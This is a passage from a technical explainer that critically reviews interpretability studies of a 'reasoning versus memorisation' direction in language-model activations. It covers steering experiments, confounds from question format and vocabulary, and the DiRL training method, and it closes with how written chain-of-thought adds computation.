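MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with more than 12,000 questions in 14 fields and ten options per question. Its reasoning and recall questions make the fairest comparison, because both sets have the same format and language. But the result depends on how GPT-4o divided the questions.

The researchers asked GPT-4o to score each question from 0 (pure recall) to 1 (strictly multi-step reasoning). They told it to add 0.5 if the question contained numbers, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion, and to subtract 0.4 if the answer appeared word for word in science textbooks. A question with numbers and one calculation step therefore scores 0.8 and counts as reasoning. One example in the instructions, a legal question about a landlord's liability for a neighbour's injury, scores only 0.35, although according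 to the explanation it takes several steps of reasoning.

By these rules, a question without numbers can hardly count as reasoning unless GPT-4o treats the deductions needed to answer it as calculations. The other two reasoning sets contain only maths. The resulting direction may therefore separate calculation from everything else, including verbal reasoning.

In the published version of the study, Hong and colleagues added a check of GPT-4o's scores. Three of the researchers scored 100 questions by the same rules, and their average scores correlated at 0.851 with GPT-4o's. When the scores were reduced to two classes, the three researchers' agreement with each other was 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People and GPT-4o therefore apply the rules in much the same way, but because they all followed the same rules, they could agree this closely even if the rules didn't measure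 reasoning.

### From two averages to a direction

The models were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and OLMo 2 7B. Hong and colleagues tested each as a base model, which has only had pretraining, and in a version with further training to follow instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its answer. At each layer, they then subtracted one average from the other:

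r = (average of h over reasoning questions) − (average of h over recall questions)

Here h is the activation for one question, and r is the reasoning direction, which the researchers call a linear reasoning feature. To steer the model, they add a multiple of r to the activation:

h′ = h + αr

They also give a formula for removing whatever the activation contains along the direction:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂, where r̂ = r / |r|

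The vector r̂ points in the same direction as r but has length 1. The dot product r̂ · h, called the projection, measures how far h extends in that direction.

An example with two dimensions instead of several thousand shows what these operations do. Suppose two reasoning questions have activations (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two recall questions have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), so r = (3, 0) and r̂ = (1, 0). A new question has the activation (2, 5). Adding half of r gives

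(2, 5) + 0.5 × (3, 0) = (3.5, 5)

which moves the question most of the way to the reasoning average along the first axis. The second number stays the same, because r has no component in that dimension. Removing the component along r gives

(2, 5) − 2 × (1, 0) = (0, 5)

Removal moves the question to 0 on the first axis, which is below the recall average of 1 and lower than any of the original questions, so zero is not a neutral point here. Setting α to −1/3 instead would bring the question level with the recall average.

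For the same reason, a positive projection doesn't necessarily mean that a question requires reasoning. In the example, even the recall questions have a projection of 1, and the midpoint between the two averages is 2.5. Hong and colleagues report that in their eight models, reasoning questions mostly had positive projections and recall questions mostly negative ones, especially in the middle layers. Zero therefore fell between the groups in those layers, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

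In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) calculated such a direction in the last layer of two Qwen3 models and used it to guide training. They classed a response as reasoning if the average activation over its tokens had a positive projection onto it, and as memorisation otherwise. Even after training that favoured reasoning, 60 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's responses to problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition counted as memorisation. The model may have relied on familiar patterns that often, or zero may be the wrong boundary. They also calculated the direction from the ends of questions, so it may mean something different in the middle of an answer.

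### How clean is the separation?

Hong and colleagues visualised the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They plotted the questions along the top two directions in a middle layer of each base model. In all four models, a straight line separated most reasoning questions from most recall questions. The first direction was close to r, so the difference between the groups was also one of the largest differences among the activations overall.

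Some separation is inevitable along the line between two groups' averages, because in thousands of dimensions those averages nearly always differ. The result is interesting because each set of questions fell on the expected side. Maths problems in many languages appeared together, while Chinese humanities questions appeared with English factual questions. Within MMLU-Pro, physics questions and history questions that GPT-4o had classed as reasoning were also on the same side. The direction therefore can't represent only subject or language.

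Hong and colleagues calculated the direction from the same six sets of questions they tested it on, and they present the separation in plots rather than as a percentage of correctly classified questions. A harder test would calculate the direction from some of the sets and try it on the others. Xia and colleagues report that their direction classified about 92 per cent of examples correctly in Qwen3-1.7B and more than 84 per cent in Qwen3-4B, but they used a somewhat different mix of questions, so these figures are only a rough guide to the original study. Length and vocabulary might also explain part of the separation. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) describes a similar direction in Qwen3-0.6B as a separator of task groups rather than a causal mechanism.

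Hong and colleagues also argue that the direction is a scale, with questions that need both recall and reasoning in the middle. They compared each MMLU-Pro question's projection onto the direction with the score GPT-4o gave it. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the questions in the same order, was 0.840 in Llama 3 8B and 0.752 in Mistral 7B.

These correlations are high, but the direction could produce them by separating two groups of questions, without ranking the questions within each group. Suppose half the questions have high scores and half have low ones. If the direction puts every high-scoring question above every low-scoring one but orders the questions within each half at random, the correlation is 0.75. It can reach about 0.87 if many questions share the same score, as they do here. The researchers also describe the projections as rising progressively from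 one score to the next. This is better evidence for a scale than the correlation, and reporting a separate correlation for each half would have strengthened it.

As a further check, the researchers looked at two sets of programming tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Programming requires a model both to recall a language's features and to work out a solution, and the tasks fell close to the boundary, as the researchers expected. But they could also fall there because the direction is unrelated to programming. If r represented the difference between maths and general knowledge, for example, code might well be in the middle because it is neither. One could tell these explanations apart by testing prompts that require hardly any recall or reasoning, such as a request to repeat a sentence. If these also fell near the boundary, a position there would not imply a mixture of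 recall and reasoning.

The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, but not OLMo 2, had very similar patterns in how strongly questions aligned with the direction in each layer. Hong and colleagues suggest that models develop the direction in pretraining, not in later training. This is plausible, because Nepal and colleagues found that the layers most important for maths were the same before and after further training. However, two models could have the same pattern of alignment even if their directions were different.

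### Steering the models

Projections show what researchers can read from the activations, but not whether the direction affects the answers. To test this, Hong and colleagues added r, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the activation of every question token in one layer. They used a positive α for the reasoning sets and a negative α for the recall sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after steering.

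| Base model | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 |
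| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Of the 24 scores, 22 rose, by as much as 15.5 percentage points, and two didn't change. Eight of the gains were only 0.8 to 1.2 points. OLMo 2 gained 0.8 points on GSM8K, which is about ten more correct answers out of 1,319. Its score there is low, with a sampling error of about 0.9 points, and the researchers don't report how much the results vary by chance.

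The procedure also favours gains. The researchers chose the sign of the push by dataset type, then tuned its strength in steps of 0.05 on separate validation questions. Using separate questions was the right precaution, but the tuning would probably have eliminated any strength that made answers worse, so the lack of losses in the table is not surprising. The table also doesn't show results for the opposite sign. If a push towards reasoning had improved PopQA scores as well, the gain from pushing towards recall would be weak evidence about recall.

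Another problem is that some models did unusually badly before steering. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 7B base model scores 67.5 per cent on GSM8K, while Hong and colleagues measured 11.5 per cent. The paper also reports a score of 31.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro as a whole, well above the model's scores on either part in the table, even after steering. The model's 11.3 per cent on the reasoning part before steering is barely better than guessing among ten options.

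Different prompts and scoring rules can account for some of this gap. Hong and colleagues also limited every response to 200 tokens, so a model that wrote a long solution could run out of space before giving its answer. Steering that made solutions shorter or answers clearer would then raise the score without improving the reasoning. This can't fully explain the results for every model, because Gemma's steered scores on the two parts of MMLU-Pro, 50.1 and 44.7 per cent, are both above the 42.0 per cent in the OLMo 2 report. Still, one would need to check the length and format of the responses before attributing the gains to reasoning.

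The most useful causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Hong and colleagues varied the steering strength, α, from −0.10 to 0.15 on the same three datasets. All four models did better on GSM8K and a set of varied maths problems as α rose above zero, and steadily better on the recall part of MMLU-Pro as α fell. Steering that merely disrupted the models would probably harm performance on all three datasets, so the opposite effects suggest that the direction influences something that matters differently for reasoning and recall questions.

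Pushing the model along this direction may change something other than reasoning. It might make the model more likely to write out a calculation instead of answering at once, which would help with maths but could add needless text to factual answers. Or it might make the model treat its input more like a maths problem. The researchers report no control using random vectors of the same length, which would test whether the particular direction matters at all. They could also have pushed along a difference unrelated to reasoning, such as that between long and short factual questions.

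### The 184 misplaced questions

Some MMLU-Pro questions fell on the opposite side of the boundary from the label GPT-4o had given them. Hong and colleagues suspected that the model was using the wrong ability on these questions. They selected 184 that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and pushed the activations towards the side that matched the label. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.21, which means the model then answered about 39 of the questions correctly.

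The starting accuracy was zero because the researchers had chosen only questions the model got wrong. Accuracy could not fall, and any change that affected the answers would probably have made a few of them right. Random choice among the nine other options would have got about 11 per cent right, or 20 questions, and the actual result is nearly twice as good. But random choice is a low standard, because a model with some relevant information may switch to the right answer after any small disturbance. A fair test would include misplaced questions that the model had answered correctly, and count how many of those the push changed to wrong answers.

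The researchers give two examples. In one, the model had to find the speed of a sound wave whose frequency is four times that of a wave with speed v. It first reasoned that the speed would be v/4. After steering, it correctly answered that the speed is still v because speed does not depend on frequency. In the other, it first gave the speed of a 4G network as 10 gigabits per second, and after steering it gave the expected range of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second.

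These examples don't support Hong and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning errors may occur because a model fails to activate its general thinking abilities sufficiently. GPT-4o had classed both questions as recall, so the researchers pushed the model away from reasoning, and they describe the first error as overthinking. It is also debatable whether the model misplaced the sound question. A student could remember the answer or infer it from the fact that the speed of sound depends on the medium, so GPT-4o's label may be wrong.

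### Had the models memorised GSM8K?

The study's main test of memorisation used maths problems from GSM-Symbolic, which has 100 templates based on GSM8K questions and 50 versions of each. The versions differ in their numbers and other details. A model that has memorised a GSM8K question instead of learning the method should do worse on the new versions than on the original.

When Hong and colleagues pushed the models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. At α = −0.05, GSM8K scores rose slightly. The researchers infer that the models may have seen GSM8K in training and partly answer it from memory, which would explain why suppressing reasoning does little damage there.

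If this is right, the models should also do better on the original GSM8K questions than on the new versions in GSM-Symbolic when nobody steers them. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a later model in the OLMo family, gives scores that seem to confirm this. OLMo 2 7B got 67.1 per cent on GSM8K and 38.8 per cent on GSM-Symbolic, and Gemma 2 9B got 68.5 and 45.1 per cent. OLMo 2's training data also included GSM8K's training questions but not, as far as its developers report, the test questions.

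But memorisation may explain only a small part of these gaps. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the original GSM-Symbolic tests and found that Gemma 2 9B scored 69.0 per cent on the base questions and 61.1 per cent on the variants, a gap of 8 points, compared with 23 in the Olmo 3 report. An earlier version of Mistral 7B scored 38.0 and 33.0 per cent. The Olmo 3 gap may be larger because the templates cover only 100 questions, which could be harder than GSM8K as a whole. The new numbers in the variants may also make some calculations harder.

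Difficulty could also affect the steering results. If GSM-Symbolic is harder for a model, its solutions there may be easier to disrupt, so almost any unhelpful steering would harm them more. Hong and colleagues could have reduced this problem by comparing each template with its own original question. The slight improvement on GSM8K at α = −0.05 fits their explanation better than it fits a difference in difficulty, but without error estimates it could be chance.

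The memorisation account is also in some tension with the rest of the study. GSM8K was one of the sets the researchers used to define the reasoning side of the direction, and most of its questions fell there. If the models answered many of these questions from memory, a position on the reasoning side may only indicate that a question looks like it requires reasoning, and doesn't reliably indicate that the model is reasoning.

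The correlations of 0.840 and 0.752 are between activation along the direction and GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needs. Those ratings are the same for every model, so the correlations don't test the claim in the study's introduction that activation along the direction correlates strongly with how well a model generalises. The researchers could test it by checking whether, among the 100 original questions, the model solves more of the 50 variants of those with higher projections.

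### Is the direction a switch?

Hong and colleagues describe the direction as a general mechanism for switching between reasoning and memorisation, but the pushes in their published range are too small to test this directly. Because r is the distance between the two averages, α = 0.15 moves an activation by only 15 per cent of that distance. In the two-dimensional example, it would move the question from 2 to 2.45 on the first axis, still short of the midpoint. The real push applies to every token of the question, so its total effect may be larger. But accuracy changed gradually with α, which looks more like continuous adjustment than a switch between two modes.

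If the direction mediates reasoning, a model should reason worse without it. The researchers give the formula for removing the component along r, but all the results they report come from adding or subtracting a multiple of r. They therefore tested whether doing so can change performance, not whether the model normally needs the direction. Removal would set every question's projection onto r to zero, which may be an unusual value for the model. They could avoid this by setting each projection to the average of the two groups instead.

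Xia and colleagues' training method might seem to offer independent support. It gave larger rewards to responses on the reasoning side of their direction than to those on the memorisation side, especially when a reasoning-side response differed from the others on that side. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 83.0 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style maths questions, compared with 77.4 per cent after standard training and 79.5 per cent with the best alternative they tested. It also did better on GSM-Symbolic than with either of the two alternatives tested there.

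These results show that the direction can be a useful training signal. The researchers removed or changed other parts of their method to test it, such as the division into two groups, but did not replace the direction with a random one. Rewarding responses that resemble worked maths could improve maths scores even if the direction has no special role in reasoning.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only fairly small models, and that larger ones reason much better. They also note that they defined memorisation as failing when a question changes, whereas other researchers define it by whether a model's answer changes after a similar example is removed from its training data. The two definitions may describe different mechanisms. Most of their problems have short answers, so they leave open whether the direction could help a model with longer written reasoning.

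## Does the direction track reasoning or the form of the question?

Maths problems are usually longer than trivia questions, contain more numbers and use different words and notation. A direction that separates the two groups perfectly could reflect any of these differences rather than the reasoning the problems require.

Hong and colleagues measured the direction at the last token of the question, which adds to the problem because that token's activation contains information that attention heads have gathered from the whole prompt. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, compared prompts that differed in a single token, such as a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, a probe that compared the variants of a question identified the colour word from the last token's activation at least 99 per cent of the time. Digits left similar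 traces in two ordinary Qwen2.5 models. A word or symbol that is more common in maths problems than in trivia can therefore leave a trace in the difference between the two averages.

### Length and vocabulary

Nabi tested how well such surface features separate the groups, using Qwen3-0.6B. Nabi first compared MATH-500 with PopQA, and a classifier using only prompt length was right about 96.5 per cent of the time. Pairing questions of almost equal length left only 20 questions, so Nabi added GSM8K and TriviaQA and matched the two groups by length in bands of ten tokens. This gave 200 reasoning and 200 recall questions.

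| Classifier | Accuracy on the 400 questions |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | 64.8% |
| Word counts, with more weight on rarer words | 96.0% |
| One direction, at the best layer | 99.8% |
| All 1,024 dimensions of the activation | 99.8% |
| The same probe trained on random labels | 48.8% |

Matching removed most of the information in question length, but not in vocabulary. The direction classified 399 questions correctly, compared with 384 for word counts. This difference of only 15 questions could reflect how much reasoning a question needs, but it could also reflect word order or layout, which word counts don't capture.

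The results from early layers make the simpler explanation more plausible. Nabi also measured how often a randomly chosen reasoning question scores higher than a randomly chosen recall question. It was 99.1 per cent of the time for word counts and already about 99.2 per cent for the direction after the first of the model's 28 layers. One layer is probably too little computation to determine what kind of thinking a question requires, but it could easily be enough to detect some of the words.

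Nabi argues that the distinction is essentially one-dimensional, because a single direction did as well as the full activation. But both made only one mistake in 400, so the full activation had almost no room to do better. There was also more than one such direction. A second one, taken from a trained classifier, worked equally well, although in the middle layers its cosine with the first fell to about 0.73. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

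Nabi did not test whether a direction found on GSM8K and PopQA also works on MATH-500 and TriviaQA. If the direction represents reasoning, it should work as well on the new datasets, while a classifier based on word counts should do worse.

### When each kind of reasoning has its own dataset

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, examined a similar problem in Qwen3-14B. They compared three kinds of reasoning with each other, not reasoning with recall. In deduction the conclusion must follow from the premises, in induction one generalises from observations, and in abduction one looks for the best explanation. They took 250 questions of each kind, all from a single benchmark:

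| Kind | Benchmark | Task | Options | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | Draw a conclusion from a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge | Answer a science question | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abduction | αNLI | Choose the explanation that fits two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

They switched off the model's thinking mode and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the kind of reasoning every time. A probe for the benchmark's name was necessarily just as accurate, because the two labels divide the questions in exactly the same way.

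Sahoo and colleagues then tried to find out which aspects of format were responsible. The probe was still almost perfect when they used only the two benchmarks with four options, so the number of options can't be the whole explanation. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3 per cent. That score must be a mistake or the result of a badly fitted classifier, since two options always mean αNLI, and guessing the same one of the other two benchmarks for every four-option question would give 66.7 per cent overall.

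Their main control was a regression that predicted each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on the remainder. The probe's accuracy fell from 100 to about 33.5 per cent, which is chance level. They conclude that format explains the whole separation.

However, the subtraction would have produced this result whatever the activations represented. Suppose one number in the activation averages 2 for deduction, 5 for induction and 9 for abduction. Subtracting each benchmark's average makes all three averages zero, which leaves a linear probe with practically nothing to use, even if that number represented the kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine information, and suggest removing only the effects of the number of options and the response length.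 They left that test for later, so their study leaves open whether the probe detects the kind of reasoning or the format of the question.

They also compared the model's written solutions with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, using the model's own activations to measure similarity. The closest description matched the intended kind in 42.5 per cent of cases, against 33.3 per cent by chance. They take this as evidence that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But they did not check the measure against human judgement, and the intended labels are doubtful because a model can answer many science questions from memory.

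Finally, they steered the model on up to 15 questions that it had got wrong. Pushing activations from one kind of reasoning towards another corrected 40.0 per cent of the answers, while random directions of the same length corrected 31.7 per cent on average. If they used all 15 questions, that is six corrections compared with an average of just under five. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The experiment is much too small to rule out a real effect.

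The random directions corrected almost a third of the wrong answers, about as many as one would expect if the model switched at random to one of the other three options. This supports the suspicion that any disturbance might have corrected some of the 184 answers that Hong and colleagues tried to correct by steering.

The ambiguity about datasets also applies to reasoning and recall. Each dataset in Nabi's study falls entirely under either reasoning or recall, and so does every benchmark that Hong and colleagues used except MMLU-Pro, one of their five.

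### What differences in format and language can't explain

The best reply to this criticism is that the direction separates varied questions. Hong and colleagues' two groups both include multiple-choice and open questions, and both include Chinese questions. Neither answer format nor language alone can therefore produce the separation, and word counts from English questions would be of little use on Chinese ones.

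But numbers are a surface feature that could remain through all these changes. School maths problems contain them in any language, and GPT-4o split the MMLU-Pro questions using rules that added half a point for them. Hong and colleagues' main results don't include a baseline classifier that only counts digits, which would show how much of the separation numbers explain.

Xia and colleagues partly addressed this confound when they calculated their version of the direction. They asked GPT-4o to rate 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, then added the demanding ones to the reasoning group and the routine ones to the recall group. A routine problem might only require putting values into an area formula, while a demanding one might need an extra line in the diagram or a proof by cases. They told GPT-4o not to give a problem a higher score just because it contained numbers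 or mathematical notation.

Both sides of the comparison include maths questions, so the direction should depend less on the difference between maths and trivia. But the researchers report its accuracy only for all the questions together, and the other datasets could account for most of that accuracy. Its accuracy on MATH alone would be much more informative. Even within MATH, demanding problems may be longer than easier ones or come from different areas of mathematics.

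### Rewarding solutions on the reasoning side

Xia and colleagues' training method, DiRL, is the main practical use of the direction so far. It modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the model wrote 16 solutions to each maths problem, and a program gave each a reward of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. GRPO makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely. DiRL changes the rewards as follows:

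1. Before training, the researchers calculate the direction in the last layer, and they keep it fixed from then on.
2. They average the activations over each solution's tokens. If the average has a positive projection onto the direction, the solution goes into the reasoning group, and otherwise into the memorisation group.
3. They estimate how learning from each solution would change the model, with more weight on tokens that have a high projection.
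4. They give each solution a novelty score from 0 to 1, which is high if this change differs from the changes that solutions in the reasoning group would cause.
5. They multiply the novelty score by a strength λ, then add the result to the reward in the reasoning group and subtract it in the memorisation group.

With λ = 1, a correct solution with a novelty score of 0.8 receives 1.8 in the reasoning group but only 0.2 in the memorisation group. With λ = 1.5, which gave the best results, the method can give a higher reward to a wrong solution than to a correct one because of where their activations lie. A wrong solution in the reasoning group can receive up to −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a correct one in the memorisation group can receive as little as 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

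It still improved the models in mathematics and other subjects. After training on MATH problems alone, Qwen3-4B solved 39.9 per cent of GPQA's science questions, compared with 32.3 per cent after standard GRPO and 35.9 per cent with the best alternative. In the same order, the scores were 58.3, 52.7 and 54.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, and 18.3, 10.4 and 15.6 per cent on AIME 2025.

Xia and colleagues see these gains as a sign that the method strengthens reasoning and suppresses memorisation. The division into two groups does seem to matter, since performance fell substantially when they removed it. But rewarding varied solutions that resemble worked maths might help with science questions too, whatever the direction represents. With DiRL, 60.0 per cent of Qwen3-4B's AIME 2025 solutions fell in the reasoning group, compared with 45.8 per cent with the best alternative. This was to be expected,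 because DiRL rewards solutions for falling in that group.

A more direct check would change the numbers in problems that the model solved correctly. If the labels are right, the model should then fail more often on problems it had first solved with a memorisation-group solution than on those it had solved with a reasoning-group one. Repeating the training with a direction that separates long solutions from short ones would show whether length alone could produce the gains.

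### Does the direction stay the same during training?

DiRL relies on a direction calculated before training, so it matters whether that direction still separates reasoning questions from recall questions afterwards. The information that distinguishes them can persist even if the direction does not. For example, suppose the recall questions average (0, 0) and the reasoning questions average (10, 0), and training moves the reasoning average to (4.5, 8.9). The averages are still about 10 apart, so a new classifier could separate the groups as well as before. But the cosine between the old and new directions is only 0.45, and the averages are only 4.5 apart along the old direction.

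Nabi reports almost exactly this. In a version of Qwen3-0.6B that someone else had trained with GRPO on GSM8K, a new classifier was still right 99.5 per cent of the time. But the cosine between the directions before and after training averaged 0.453 across layers (an angle of about 63 degrees) and fell to 0.17 around layer 15. Nabi did not report how well the old direction separated the trained model's activations. It might still have separated them quite well, since an average cosine of 0.453 is far above the 0.03 or so typical of two random directions in 1,024 dimensions.

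It is also unclear whether GRPO caused the rotation. According to the *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*, the trained model started from Qwen3-0.6B, which Qwen had already trained further after pretraining. Qwen publishes the pretrained-only version as Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Nabi describes the model used for comparison as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", which could mean either version. *Qwen3 From Scratch*, one such custom implementation, can load both sets of weights. If Nabi loaded the pretrained-only version, the measured rotation includes the effects of Qwen's own later training as well as any effects of GRPO.

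The page for Open Post-Training System's *Qwen3-0.6B RLVR-GRPO*, a model from Nabi's own training project, lists Qwen3-0.6B as its base, so Nabi may have used the right weights here too. But the change in activations looks too large for the GRPO run, which raised the model's GSM8K score only from 56.3 to 60.7 per cent. In the last layer, the average cosine between the two models' activations on the same question was only 0.49.

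Xia and colleagues found a much smaller rotation. They directly tested the stability that Nabi says methods like DiRL only assume, by recalculating the direction at intervals during their own training. By the end, it had turned by 5.75 degrees in Qwen3-1.7B and 4.86 degrees in Qwen3-4B. The original direction also remained usable, with accuracy falling only from 92.6 to 92.4 per cent in the smaller model. Their results are better evidence about GRPO than Nabi's because they knew which weights they had started from, but they examined only the last layer, and Nabi found the largest rotation in the middle layers.

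Nabi's larger figure may therefore come partly from training before GRPO. This would fit *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025), in which Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained the same model on the same maths problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, changed its scores on maths and general knowledge more than reinforcement learning did, but they did not compare the effects on the reasoning direction.

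A direction can remain useful even after extensive training. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* identified a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking in the reasoning model DeepSeek derived from it, meaning that the model abandons a line of thought and tries another. This causal effect shows more than a high cosine alone would.

### The same question answered in two ways

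All these studies of the reasoning direction label questions by their content or dataset, not by how the model answers them, so a model may answer a question labelled as reasoning from memory. MGSM is one of the datasets used to define the reasoning side of the direction. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models sometimes answer MGSM problems correctly without writing any reasoning, either because they work out the answer internally or because they have memorised it.

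A decisive test would compare a model's activations on questions with the same wording, some of which it answers by recall and others by inference. The activations should differ along the direction if it tracks reasoning, but not if it tracks the form of the question. No published study appears to have run this test on the reasoning direction, but several have produced suitable materials.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of a question about where the band Oasis played its first show. A model may recall the venue, the Boardwalk, directly, or it may infer the answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there where new bands played.

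Two-step questions about capitals are easier to check, because researchers can look for the intermediate entity. In Gemma-3-4B-it, *MicroLens* (2026) found Texas at the word "Dallas" from layer 7, and replacing it with California made the model answer "Sacramento". On similar questions about cities in other countries, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77 per cent of cases, which suggests, but does not establish, that the model associates city and capital directly. Merin tested similar questions in Qwen2.5-7B and found that the model did use the country, because replacing the country's representation at the city's name usually changed the answer to match. At the last token, the country was still readable but had no effect on the answer. Researchers would therefore have to intervene in each model, rather than read its activations, to establish which route it uses.

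Invented facts would give the most control. Researchers could make up several hundred towns and randomly assign them to two groups. For towns in the first group, they would train the model directly on the answer to "What is the capital of the state containing Orvel?" For the second group, they would teach it only which state each town is in and what that state's capital is. The questions would then differ only in the names. Since models often fail to combine facts they learned separately, the training would also need to include other two-step questions that use the same state capitals. Swapping the state's representation should change the answers for the second group but not the first, which would confirm that the model used two different routes.

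A similar comparison could test whether the direction is related to memorisation. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) paired well-known riddles with altered versions to which the familiar answer no longer applies. The better a model could recite the original riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) changed one statement at a time in puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If a low projection onto the direction indicates memorisation, it should predict which altered riddles and puzzles a model gets wrong by giving the original answer.

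The test would also need a steering experiment. If the direction tracks reasoning, pushing activations towards the reasoning side should help more with towns whose capitals the model has to infer than with those it can recall, and this difference should be larger than with random directions of the same length. Twenty random directions, as Sahoo and colleagues used, would barely be enough. Even if the reasoning direction outperformed all of them, the p-value would be 1/21, or about 0.048, and at least one such result would be quite likely to occur by chance if several layers or steering strengths were tried.

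## What happens inside a model when it writes its reasoning out?

Models that write out their reasoning can answer many questions that they get wrong when they have to answer immediately. GPT-4o did this with the two-step questions in SOCRATES. Researchers have traced exactly how a small transformer uses the steps it has written. For larger models, they have good evidence that the answer depends on the written steps, but they know much less about how.

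### Why writing adds computing power

Writing out its reasoning lets a model take more sequential steps than its depth allows in one pass, because each written token starts another pass. A 32-layer model can apply at most 32 layers in sequence in a single pass, but after 100 written tokens a result may have gone through 3,200 layers.

Only the token a model writes carries information from its last layer back to its first. Attention also lets later positions use activations from earlier ones, but each layer receives only the output of the layer below it, so attention alone can't move a result to a lower layer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits of information. A model therefore has to write a late layer's result as tokens before its early layers can use it, and a complicated result may take many tokens.

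The depth limit is stricter for some problems than for others. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) consider a model multiplying a list of numbers. In their simplified picture, an attention layer can multiply at most three of its input values, because it combines a query, a key and a value. The model can multiply the numbers in groups and then multiply the results, so two layers can handle 9 numbers and three layers 27, and n numbers require at least log₃ n layers. If each step needs the result of the one before and the steps can't be regrouped, the model may need a separate layer for each step. The picture leaves out the MLPs, so it gives only a rough idea of what a real model can do.

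### Parity, one digit at a time

Cabannes and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on tasks in which a model goes through a sequence and updates a result at each item. In the parity task, the model determines whether a sequence of digits contains an odd number of 1s. The result starts at 0, and the model adds each digit to it in turn, modulo 2.

Take the sequence 001011. The model receives the six digits and an end marker at position 7, then writes the result after each digit. To write each result, it uses a circuit that the researchers call an iteration head:

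1. The head in layer 1 attends to the end marker and copies its position, 7.
2. The MLP in layer 1 compares this with the position of the latest token. If that is 10, the next digit to process is number 10 − 7 + 1 = 4.
3. The head in layer 2 attends to position 4 and copies the digit there.
4. The MLP in layer 2 adds this digit to the previous result, which is already in the residual stream because it is the latest token.

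| Position of the latest token | Previous result | Digit the head in layer 2 reads | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (end marker) | 0 (starting value) | 1st: 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 2nd: 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3rd: 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 4th: 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 5th: 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 6th: 1 | 1 |

The last result is 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

The attention patterns of the trained model matched this description. When the researchers removed all attention except these two patterns, the model still made no mistakes, but when they removed either pattern, its accuracy fell almost to chance. They also trained a model only to copy digits, then retrained just the MLP in layer 2 on parity, and the model reached 100 per cent accuracy after fewer than 20 passes through the training data. The two heads therefore do in-context retrieval that would work for any task of this form, while the later MLP does the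 arithmetic. Although no single head does anything that looks like reasoning, the model reasons by repeating a lookup and a small calculation.

Parity illustrates the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence that models need it, because the order of the digits doesn't matter and a model can add them all at once and check whether the sum is odd. With short vectors of 32 numbers, models did better when they answered immediately, apparently because working out positions was harder for them than summing as many as 32 digits.

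Writing out the reasoning helped much more on a task in which order matters. Each new result is the previous one times the next number, plus 1, modulo 11. Starting from 0, the numbers 2 and 5 give 1 and then 6, whereas 5 and 2 give 1 and then 3. Order also matters in (4 + 5) × 3, but not in A + B + C. Models learned this task faster than parity, and a model that had practised it for 200 passes then learned parity in fewer than 30 more, compared with about 1,000 passes from scratch.

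### Counting records in a long text

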